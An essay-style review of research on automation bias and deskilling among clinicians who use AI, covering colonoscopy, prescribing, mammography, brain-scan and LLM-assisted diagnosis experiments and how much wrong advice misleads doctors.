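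The doctors could more easily have lost the habit of searching the whole screen. After many examinations in which a box marked each polyp, a doctor might scan less actively without noticing. Budzyń and colleagues propose that clinicians who over-rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which describes a change in attention and effort more than a loss of knowledge. A habit should also come back faster than a skill, which would fit the Norwegian result.

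Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter on the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that endoscopists who can rely on AI to spot polyps practise that part of the job less and put more effort into others, such as exposing the whole lining to the camera. They don't consider this harmful in itself, as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Skill reallocation remains a hypothesis, because a lower detection rate doesn't show that the endoscopists improved at anything else.

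Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine*, expect the problem to be worse for new doctors who have never done a task without automation. They also warn that doctors may go on repeating an AI system's biased recommendations when they work alone. Such a doctor would perform badly without the system because she had learned its mistakes, even if she had forgotten nothing. But Monteith and colleagues present no new data and acknowledge disagreement about how much reliance on technology contributes to deskilling.

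### Telling the explanations apart

Complacency, compensation and deskilling can all lead a clinician to miss something while the AI is on. Their expected effects differ more once she knows the AI is off or has seen it fail.

| | With the AI on | With the AI known to be off | After a visible AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complacency** | She checks the AI less, especially when other tasks compete for her attention | Her performance returns to normal, because there is no system to monitor | She checks the AI more closely, at least for a while |
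| **Compensation** | She takes less care or works faster because the task feels safer, even before any advice appears | She takes more care again; under full homeostasis, risk returns to the level she accepts | She takes more care if the task now feels more dangerous |
| **Deskilling** | The AI may hide her loss of skill, but she misses what it misses even when she tries | She performs worse than before she had AI and recovers only with practice | She may try harder but improves little at first |

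Losing the habit of active searching is an explanation that falls between complacency and deskilling. A doctor who had lost the habit would perform worse when the AI was first switched off, as if she had lost the skill, but should recover quickly once she noticed and began to search actively again. If the AI failed without her knowledge, all the explanations would predict missed findings, so such a failure could not distinguish between them.

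These colonoscopy studies have explored the effect of a visible failure least. In the space-capsule simulation, students who had seen the aid fail early were less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis later, but both complacency and compensation predict that. A failure that a colleague corrected would better distinguish the two. Suppose the AI misses a large polyp and a nurse watching the screen points it out. The endoscopist has learned that the AI is unreliable, so if complacency was the problem, she should start watching the AI more closely. But she has also learned that the nurse will catch what the AI misses, so the task may feel as safe as before, in which case compensation predicts little change. If she has lost skill at finding polyps, she may search harder and still miss the next one.

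## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice from prescribing, ECG and imaging systems?

In most experiments, wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate, but the size of the effect varies widely. In one experiment, false alarms had no visible effect on very experienced readers of brain scans. In another, medical students left out a safe medicine almost two-thirds of the time when the software wrongly objected to it. The variation comes partly from real differences between clinicians and tasks, and partly from how researchers measure the effect.

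### Prescribing and older software

Automation bias in hospitals predates today's AI. Lyell and colleagues (2017) list earlier experiments in which clinicians accepted wrong computer readings of ECGs and missed cancers that software had failed to mark on mammograms. In another, Goddard and colleagues asked general practitioners what they would prescribe for written cases. Wrong advice led them to change some correct answers to incorrect ones, and the effect was statistically significant.

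Computer-aided detection, the mammography software of that period, disappointed its users, and people usually blame the technology. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the team behind a newer experiment, led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane, suspects instead that radiologists relied too much on the software's marks or second-guessed first readings that had been right. If so, more accurate software may have the same problem.

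Lyell and colleagues warned the students in their experiment that the alerts had occasionally been wrong, and told them to always double-check the alerts against a drug reference built into the system. A clinical pharmacist judged one of the nine unsafe prescriptions potentially lethal and five others serious. Yet faulty support led the students to miss more unsafe medicines and leave out more safe ones.

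Nearly all the students with faulty support still opened the drug reference at least once. In some scenarios the researchers interrupted students with a dose calculation, which appeared only while a student was viewing drug information. With faulty support, 116 of the 120 students triggered the interruption, compared with 84 when the system did no checking. Of those 116, 59.5% still left out the safe medicine. Some may have been reading about a different medicine. Others probably read the right page and believed the alert anyway, much like the students in the space-capsule simulation who opened all the evidence and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

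Neither the interruptions nor longer, more complicated scenarios made a significant difference to automation bias. This is surprising, because people in the 1993 flight simulation were much worse at monitoring when they had other tasks. But they had to steer throughout, which is a far heavier burden than one interruption.

Correct alerts, on the other hand, were very valuable. Students who received them missed the unsafe medicine in only 8.3% of scenarios, 40.8 percentage points less often than on their own. With faulty support, they missed it 28.7 points more often. If *w* is the share of unsafe medicines for which the system gives no alert, its benefits and harms are equal when

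(1 − w) × 40.8 = w × 28.7

This gives a *w* of about 0.59, so on this measure the system would help overall even if it missed half of all unsafe medicines. The estimate overstates the system's benefit because it leaves out false alarms, each of which can deprive a patient of a needed medicine. It also assumes that students would trust such a poor system as much as they trusted this one.

### Simulated advice on mammograms

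The best-known experiment with radiologists is simple in design. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A category that supposedly came from an AI system appeared with each one. For the first 10 mammograms, the suggested category was always correct. For the other 40, it was wrong 12 times. The results, published in 2023, depended heavily on experience:

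| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of 12 mammograms with wrong advice, an inexperienced radiologist would therefore rate two or three correctly, and a very experienced one five or six. Inside Precision Medicine reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow advice that suggested a higher category than the true one. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

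The inexperienced radiologists were 60 points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, but the experiment can't show how much of that gap was due to the wrong advice, because nobody read the mammograms without advice. If these radiologists would have rated 70% of mammograms correctly on their own, right advice added about 10 points and wrong advice took away 50. If they would have rated only 45% correctly, right advice added 35 points and wrong advice took away 25. Both possibilities fit the published figures, but they have quite different implications for a hospital thinking of buying such a system. The mammograms with wrong advice may also have been harder, in which case some of the gap would have appeared without any advice.

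The comparison between groups has a similar weakness. The experienced radiologists may have done better with wrong advice because they were more skilled at reading mammograms, rather than better at resisting the advice. All three groups were about equally accurate with correct advice, but correct advice can hide a lack of skill. An inexperienced radiologist might have misread a mammogram without any advice, yet her error after a wrong suggestion is counted the same way as an error the suggestion caused.

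Three features of the design make it harder to apply the results to a real clinic. The researchers created the suggestions, so the errors may not resemble those of working software, which presumably fails most often on mammograms that people also find difficult. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system and probably made them easier to mislead. In the space-capsule simulation, people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its wrong diagnosis. The 30% error rate has the opposite influence, since somebody who sees a wrong suggestion every three or four mammograms has many chances to become suspicious. Nobody knows which influence was stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes evidence from simulated reading experiments as a basis for hypotheses, which seems right for the size of this effect but perhaps slightly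 too cautious about whether it exists.

According to AuntMinnieEurope, six breast radiologists in a study by Pesapane's team each read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and then with AI and a heatmap, with at least a month between sessions. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. The radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it after their first reading, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). Heatmaps roughly halved both figures.

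The 36.1% is much lower than the error rates Dratsch and colleagues reported, but those rates include every incorrect rating, even ones that differed from the advice. Pesapane's team counted only cases where the radiologist followed the altered recommendation. Even 36.1% may overstate the AI's influence, because a radiologist working alone would sometimes have chosen the same wrong category.

The least experienced radiologists followed altered recommendations in 25 of 60 cases (41.7%), and the most experienced in 18 of 60 (30.0%). Each group had only two radiologists, so one unusually trusting person could account for the difference.

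### Errors made by a real system

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes made by commercial software. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 with it six weeks later. The software had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms and marked something harmless in another 14.

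The software missed 14 cancers. The median reader found 71% of them (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it. The misses were omission errors by experienced specialists. The same specialists read the same images both times, so differences in skill or difficulty can't explain the drop.

False alarms had the opposite effect. On the 14 healthy mammograms that the software had marked, median specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it as suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did with AI. The software had placed three marks on it, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Such low scores beside a worrying patch of tissue could easily have reassured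 readers, which may explain the improvement.

Both results could also be due to the order of the readings, because every reader worked without AI first and with AI second. If readers had become less inclined to recall women for tests by the second round, for reasons unrelated to AI, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as they did. Having half of the readers start with AI would have dealt with this problem. Such a shift probably wouldn't explain the whole 32-point fall, but it could explain some of it.

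Eye-tracking gives some evidence that the AI changed how readers searched. On the cancers the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) a second with AI and 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that readers searched with less effort when the software had not highlighted the right area. But a 6% fall in the rate of fixations seems far too small to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found before. Readers probably had many of those cancers in plain view but either didn't register them or dismissed them because the software hadn't marked them.

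Hall also quotes the researchers as saying that only false suggestions altered how readers looked at the images. This can't be quite right as an account of what readers were thinking, since they couldn't know which suggestions were false. A mammogram with no marks looks the same to the reader whether the software has missed a cancer or correctly found nothing. If the absence of marks makes readers search less, it should do so in both cases. The test set contained only six healthy mammograms that the software had correctly left unmarked, so the experiment could hardly have detected the effect there. The researchers list this as a limitation, along with their use of one company's software and the readers' limited experience of working with AI.

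### Diagnosis with a biased model

Radiologists often have little more than the image, while doctors on a hospital ward also have the patient's symptoms, examination and blood tests, which ought to make wrong advice easier to resist. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states written cases with all of this information and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing each patient's acute respiratory failure.

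Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a systematically biased model made them for the other three. A systematically biased model errs in a consistent direction, like the software that rated asthma patients as low-risk.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports 572 participants in the trial, but the published abstract reports 457, of whom 231 saw predictions alone and 226 saw predictions with explanations. The 457 were randomised and completed at least one case, so the larger number probably includes people who signed up and then dropped out. Some of the 457 also seem not to have given personal details, because the abstract lists 241 women as 57.7% of participants, which implies a total of about 418.

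The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. The standard model raised this by 2.9 points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to 61.7%. Showing clinicians an explanation of the biased prediction made no significant difference. AuntMinnieEurope reports that 66.7% of participants hadn't known that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics.

An 11-point fall is small compared with the mammography results. The extra clinical information may have limited the fall, and the scoring may have made it look smaller. Clinicians judged three possible causes for each patient, so if the model was biased about only one of them, averaging over all three would dilute the effect.

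In another respect, though, this result is more worrying than the one for prescribing. By the same calculation as before, the benefit of the standard model and the harm of the biased one cancel out when 20% of predictions are biased, compared with 59% for missing alerts in the prescribing system. The threshold is lower because the standard model raised these clinicians' accuracy by only three points, whereas students gained a great deal from correct alerts. In an editorial on the trial, Khera and colleagues point out that deferring to a model may well benefit patients where it performs well and harm them where it doesn't. A hospital would therefore want to know how often a model is biased for its own patients, as well as its average accuracy.

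### Brain scans, autism and intensive care

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment on false alarms in which nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that may burst. Some harmless variations look much like one, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a branch leaves the artery, and the software had marked several of these as aneurysms. The results suggest that half of the scans carried a false alarm.

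Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Unlike the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, this experiment included unaided readings, and the three groups did about equally well in them. The very experienced readers seem to have been better at judging the software's marks, since greater skill at reading scans unaided can't explain why their results didn't drop with AI. Each group had only three readers, however.

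Results for autism are much weaker, although they look similar. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's medical notes and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each read four real cases, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. They were right 62.5% of the time when the software's suggestion was correct and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong.

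The 40.0% is four decisions out of ten, and the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant. Participants working without the software were right 66.7% of the time, more often than with correct suggestions. The comparison also did not hold the cases constant. The wrong suggestions all concerned two children, whose cases may have been harder than the rest. The preprint gives figures for both conditions for one of them, called River. Participants were right in two of six decisions with the wrong suggestion and in three of six without it.

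River's case also had a flaw. The researchers had meant to remove every statement of the diagnosis from the notes, but they accidentally left in one sentence saying that River had autism. The software suggested that River did not have autism, and four of the six participants who used it still got the answer wrong. They may have missed the sentence or trusted the software over it. Half of those without the software also got it wrong, so the case is poor evidence for either explanation.

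Leroy and colleagues put more weight on training. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who had not finished their medical training were right in none of four decisions, and those who had finished were right in four of six. The interaction between training and whether the advice was correct was statistically significant (p = 0.031). But the fully trained participants did slightly better with wrong suggestions than with correct ones (66.7% compared with 56.3%). The researchers interpret this as scepticism that can become excessive, but chance is at least as likely an explanation, because the 66.7% comes from only six decisions. The finding about confidence may matter more in practice. Participants were about as confident when the software had misled them as when it had been right, so how certain they felt wouldn't have helped them notice the errors.

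Results from intensive care are more encouraging. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, gave 38 doctors treatment recommendations from an AI system in a realistic simulation and tracked their eye movements. Some of the recommendations were unsafe. Most of the doctors promptly rejected these, and many asked a senior colleague for help. They also looked at the unsafe recommendations for longer, whereas the screening readers searched slightly less when the software had missed a cancer.

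After seeing the AI's recommendation, however, the doctors did not check it against the usual clinical sources. They seem to have recognised the bad advice from what they already knew. That works well for a dose no specialist would give but might fail with one that is only somewhat too high. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse also persuaded a few of the doctors to accept unsafe recommendations. A doctor who doubts the software may give way when a colleague sides with it, and experiments that test clinicians alone with a screen cannot detect this.

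### Why the results differ so much

The experiments with published rates compare as follows.

| Study | Task and participants | How often the advice was wrong | Result with wrong advice | Unaided control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | Prescribing; 120 medical students | Half of the scenarios with support | Missed an unsafe medicine in 77.8%, against 49.1% unaided; left out a safe one in 64.3%, against 7.4% | Yes |
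| Dratsch and colleagues | Rating mammograms; 27 radiologists | 12 of 40, after 10 correct | 19.8% to 45.5% rated correctly, against 79.7% to 82.3% with right advice | No |
| Pesapane's team, in AuntMinnieEurope | Rating mammograms; 6 radiologists | 30% | Followed in 36.1% of cases when shown first | Yes, but the 36.1% is not a comparison with it |
| Taib and colleagues | Screening mammograms; 10 readers | 28 of 60 | Found 39% of the cancers the AI missed, against 71% unaided | Yes, always first |
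| Jabbour and colleagues | Causes of respiratory failure; 457 clinicians | Biased model in 3 of 6 | 61.7% accuracy, against 73.0% unaided | Yes |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Brain scans; 9 readers | About half | Inexperienced readers cleared 23.3% of false alarms, against 63.3% unaided; very experienced readers 63.3% both times | Yes |
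| Leroy and colleagues | Autism referral; 21 clinicians and trainees | 10 of 42 decisions | 40.0% accuracy, against 62.5% with right advice | Yes, 66.7% overall |

The results differ much less when each is expressed as a share of all cases, like the 6% in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*. Multiplying each effect by how often the advice was wrong gives shares of about 6% of diagnoses for Jabbour and colleagues, 7% of mammograms for the cancers missed in Taib and colleagues' study, 11% for Pesapane's team, and 14% for unsafe medicines in the prescribing experiment.

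These percentages would not apply on a ward, because researchers make the advice wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Otherwise, they would need thousands of cases to observe a few errors. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* tested an AI tool for broader diagnosis, whose list of ten possible diagnoses left out the correct one in 8 of the 16 cases. If advice were wrong in 3% of cases and clinicians behaved as they did in the experiments, the same four effects would cause errors in about 0.3% to 1.1% of all cases.

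Experience explains some of what remains, but it seems to help more with false alarms than with findings the software misses. A specialist can look at a spot the software has marked and recognise a harmless variation. When the software misses a cancer, she has to find it herself, while the absence of marks suggests there is nothing to find. That would explain why very experienced readers of brain scans withstood false alarms completely, while screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience lost 32 points on missed cancers. It also fits the report by Challen and colleagues that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. This remains a conjecture because the comparison rests on two small experiments with different images and different readers. A single study could test it by giving the same specialists both kinds of error.

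The medical students don't fit this pattern, since false alarms affected them more than missing alerts did. But they were not experts, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. A student who doesn't know whether two drugs interact badly can't easily dismiss a false warning that they do. The students had also missed the unsafe medicine almost half the time without help, so missing alerts could not add as many errors.

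Clinicians' responses to wrong advice also depend on how obvious the error is to them. Lyell and colleagues designed the unsafe prescriptions to be unambiguous, and an experienced pharmacist would probably have caught most of them. The intensive care doctors rejected advice that immediately struck them as dangerous. Pesapane's team made the errors subtler by moving each recommendation by one category, so that even a specialist might find the AI's advice plausible. Researchers can produce almost any rate of automation bias through their choice of errors and participants, which is a good reason to prefer studies like Taib and colleagues' that use mistakes from software already on the market.

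Medical professionals are especially prone to follow wrong suggestions when they have little information with which to question them, according to earlier work summarised in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023). The radiologists in many of these experiments had less information than they would at work. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports another mammography experiment, in which readers had no earlier mammograms of the same woman to compare, although most screening services provide them. A reader who can see that a patch of tissue has looked the same for six years has a good reason to overrule the software.

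Other features of laboratory studies probably make clinicians more careful than usual. In Taib and colleagues' test set, 40 of the 60 mammograms showed cancer, and a reader who knows or guesses that cancers are common will search hard for them. The cancer-enriched study therefore states that its rates are not estimates for ordinary screening, but that its comparisons between ways of working still hold.

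Suppose 60 of 10,000 women in a screening programme have cancer, and the software marks 54 of the cancers along with 540 healthy mammograms. The remaining 9,406 mammograms contain six cancers, or about one in 1,600. A reader who gets through 100 mammograms a day would come across a cancer the software had missed about once every 17 working days, and a quick glance would have given the right answer on all the other unmarked mammograms.

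## Do language models mislead clinicians in the same way?

Wrong advice from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, also makes doctors less accurate. Nobody seems to have shown that it misleads them more than the same advice from a textbook or a colleague would. In most studies so far, doctors did better with a model than without one, although some changed right answers to wrong ones.

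### How advice in prose differs

A drug alert makes one claim, which a doctor can look up, while an LLM's answer may contain a dozen, most of them right. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2026) compares two answers about a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who wanted to continue treatment after a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. GPT-5.5 gave the stronger answer, which was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested trying the drug again cautiously, with steroids and antihistamines beforehand, a slower infusion and checks of her vital signs every 15 minutes. Those precautions make sense for a patient who is going to have the infusion, so a doctor could check each one without finding the mistake, which was the decision to give the drug again.

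Omissions are even harder to notice. An LLM's plan still looks complete to the doctor when it leaves out an essential blood test, whereas older software that misses something shows her no alert or mark. Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent LLMs, and four medical systems that look up sources before answering, on questions like those generalists send to specialists. Depending on the system, following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

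A doctor also chooses when to consult an LLM and what to tell it, whereas an alert appears whether or not she wants it. If she asks only when she is unsure, she gets help when she most needs it but is least able to spot a mistake. If she mentions only the findings that fit her first impression, the model's answer may well repeat that impression and add reasons for it. These risks are plausible, but the studies below don't measure them.

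The explanations an LLM gives for its advice could help or harm. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make the advice seem more credible. Explanations also give the doctor something to check. But Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, warn that a model's written reasoning can be an after-the-fact justification that leaves out the information that produced the answer. A doctor can therefore check the explanation carefully and still not know why the model chose its diagnosis.

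### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) describes a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources, or both.

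Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. The cases appeared in random order, so doctors could not predict which advice would be wrong.

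Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) sets out the scoring plan. Doctors listed three possible diagnoses and earned a point for each plausible one. They earned up to two points for findings that supported or opposed a diagnosis, up to two for their top diagnosis, and up to two for each of three next steps. Each case received a percentage score. Doctors who chose the wrong diagnosis could still earn points for sound reasoning or a useful test.

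Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose advice contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the two groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

The loss on the altered cases was probably larger than the average, which includes three cases with sound advice. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, doctors lost about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points per altered case.

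The outcome was a score, so none of these figures is the share of wrong advice that doctors followed. The figures also don't show how much worse the doctors did than they would have done alone because, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, no group worked without AI. On the altered cases, doctors with wrong advice would have scored roughly 57%. If they would have scored only 60% alone, most of the difference between the groups came from the help the other group received.

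The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect doctors from wrong advice. Untrained doctors might have done worse, but the trial couldn't test this because every doctor had taken the training. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether nudges could reduce automation bias.

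### Would any wrong advice have done the same?

In a reply to the first trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that its result resembles the known effect of giving doctors any inaccurate information. Older research on diagnostic suggestions fits this objection. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis* describes a study in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggestions than to reject incorrect ones, regardless of the order of the suggestions. If people generally find it easier to accept a diagnosis than to reject one, a wrong answer from ChatGPT could lower scores even if doctors trust computers no more than other sources.

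The objection is a good one, because both groups in the trial received advice from the same source. To answer it, researchers would need other groups that received exactly the same recommendations but believed that a colleague had written them. They could then calculate how much of the harm came from the belief that the advice came from AI:

effect of the AI label = loss from wrong advice labelled "AI" − loss from the same advice labelled "colleague"

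If wrong advice lowered doctors' scores by 14 points under both labels, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If it lowered them by 14 points when labelled as AI advice but only 5 when labelled as a colleague's, 9 of the 14 points would be due to the label. Wrong advice could also lower scores more under the colleague label, since a junior doctor may defer more to a consultant than to a chatbot. A textbook would be a less exact comparison because it doesn't discuss a particular patient, but a passage presented as a textbook extract could test whether printed authority has the same effect. A group given no advice would show how well the doctors did alone.

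If doctors trust AI more than they trust colleagues, a hospital could reduce that extra trust by teaching its staff to be more sceptical of AI. If colleagues mislead doctors just as easily, scepticism about AI would only make doctors ignore good advice, and the hospital should put more effort into making the advice accurate. LLMs could still cause more harm in total than colleagues, because a doctor can consult an LLM about every patient, while a colleague has time for only a few.

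Doctors can also reach the same wrong answer as the software without seeing its answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and generated diagnoses. The doctors couldn't see its diagnoses in about half of the consultations, chosen at random.

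When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestions were visible and 38.8% if they were hidden. The visible suggestions may therefore have caused only about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and even that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). A high rate of agreement is to be expected even when the suggestions are hidden, because the cases were difficult and the assistant had only the conversation to go on. If the doctor didn't ask the crucial question, neither of them had the answer.

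The assistant also helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their three answers in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. They had no reference books or other aids in either condition, so the gain over ordinary practice could be smaller. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

### Better answers with false reliance

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used an LLM's own mistakes instead of planting errors. Their system, CORA, searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answered multiple-choice questions using Llama-4 Scout, and cited the passages it had used. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, first on their own. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change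 their own.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, a gain of 11.8 percentage points. Only one doctor did worse with CORA than without it. The published counts make it possible to reconstruct what happened in the 736 decisions:

| Doctor's first answer | When CORA was right | When CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 decisions, 6 changed to wrong | 48 decisions, 17 changed to wrong |
| Wrong | 171 decisions, 110 changed to right | 44 decisions, none changed to right |

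CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%), and the doctor had been right at first in 48 of those (52%). Doctors gave up their correct answer in 17 of these 48 cases, a switching rate of 35.4%. Those 17 cases were about 2.3% of all decisions, whereas CORA helped doctors correct 15%.

The 44 decisions in which the doctor and CORA were both wrong matter as much as the 17. None of the doctors found the right answer on a second look. CORA may have confirmed the doctor's mistake in some cases and offered a different wrong answer in others. The experiment had no group that took a second look without CORA, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes the doctors would have corrected on their own, and some of the 11.8-point gain could come from thinking again.

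Doctors were more likely to follow CORA's advice when they thought at least one cited passage supported it. When CORA was wrong, they abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases where they saw support, but in only 2 of 25 where they saw none. When CORA was correct, they accepted its advice in 77% of cases where they saw support, compared with 34% where they didn't.

Doctors judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged the evidence more generously. The citations themselves may not have made doctors less sceptical. Chanda and colleagues told doctors to judge the answer and the passages separately, but they acknowledge that they did not vary the quality of the citations experimentally. They suggest pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely share their topic.

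They also argue that their doctors did not show automation bias as usually described, because a biased doctor would almost never resist wrong advice. That standard is too strict, since many of the radiologists and medical students in earlier experiments resisted wrong advice, and the advice still made them less accurate. A doctor who changes a third of her right answers when the software disagrees is relying on it too much in those cases, even if she is more accurate overall with it.

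### When doctors leave out good advice

The physician part of *First, do NOHARM* points to the opposite problem. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 101 American generalist physicians to write plans for six cases each. The physicians had only conventional resources for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and any resources they liked, including AI, for the other two. The researchers varied the order.

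An automated grader scored each plan against lists of actions that specialists had rated. The score combines the share of the plan's actions that were appropriate and the share of the necessary actions it included, with more weight for potentially severe errors. Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources alone. The gain was modest, and assisted physicians scored below the best models working alone.

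Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent the assistant any messages, and those who did sent an average of only 1.8 per case. They often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their own plans, mistakes included, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

The study gives no rate of automation bias because Wu and colleagues planted no errors and counted the good recommendations that physicians left out, not the bad ones they followed. Some omissions may have been deliberate. Many of the missing actions were counselling and follow-up, which a busy generalist might not think necessary to write down. The grader also often marked an action as missing when a plan implied it but did not state it.

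A doctor can rely on an LLM both too much and too little with the same patient. She might accept its wrong diagnosis but ignore its sound suggestion of a further test. A measure of her general trust in AI would miss this, because the first error calls for more scepticism and the second for less.

### When changing one's mind is right

Doctors can change their answers after reading an LLM's advice without showing automation bias. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions about the case and could revise each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4. The researchers had prepared the advice for two questions, and the physicians chatted with the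 model themselves for the other two.

Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the first question, about what to do with the patient. Only 12% of physicians initially gave the right answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have had the patient return in a week. A rule against changing answers would have left these 88% with the wrong one.

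The experiment provides little evidence about whether physicians resist wrong advice, because the prepared advice on the first question was right. It also had no group that reconsidered their answers without AI, and it used a single case. The model also had the advantage of a written description of subtle changes on the patient's ECG, which some physicians had missed when they looked at the tracing. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the gain, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without those changes.

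Access to an LLM does not always produce such gains. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, found no significant improvement over conventional resources, even though the model did better alone. Doctors in that trial could have gained more by changing their answers more often, as long as the answers they changed were wrong.

### Does fluent prose make wrong advice more convincing?

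Fluent prose may well make people more likely to accept an answer, but no clinical study described here has isolated the effect of fluency. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. LLM answers differ from alerts in wording, length, the reasons given and often accuracy, so comparing the two couldn't show which difference mattered.

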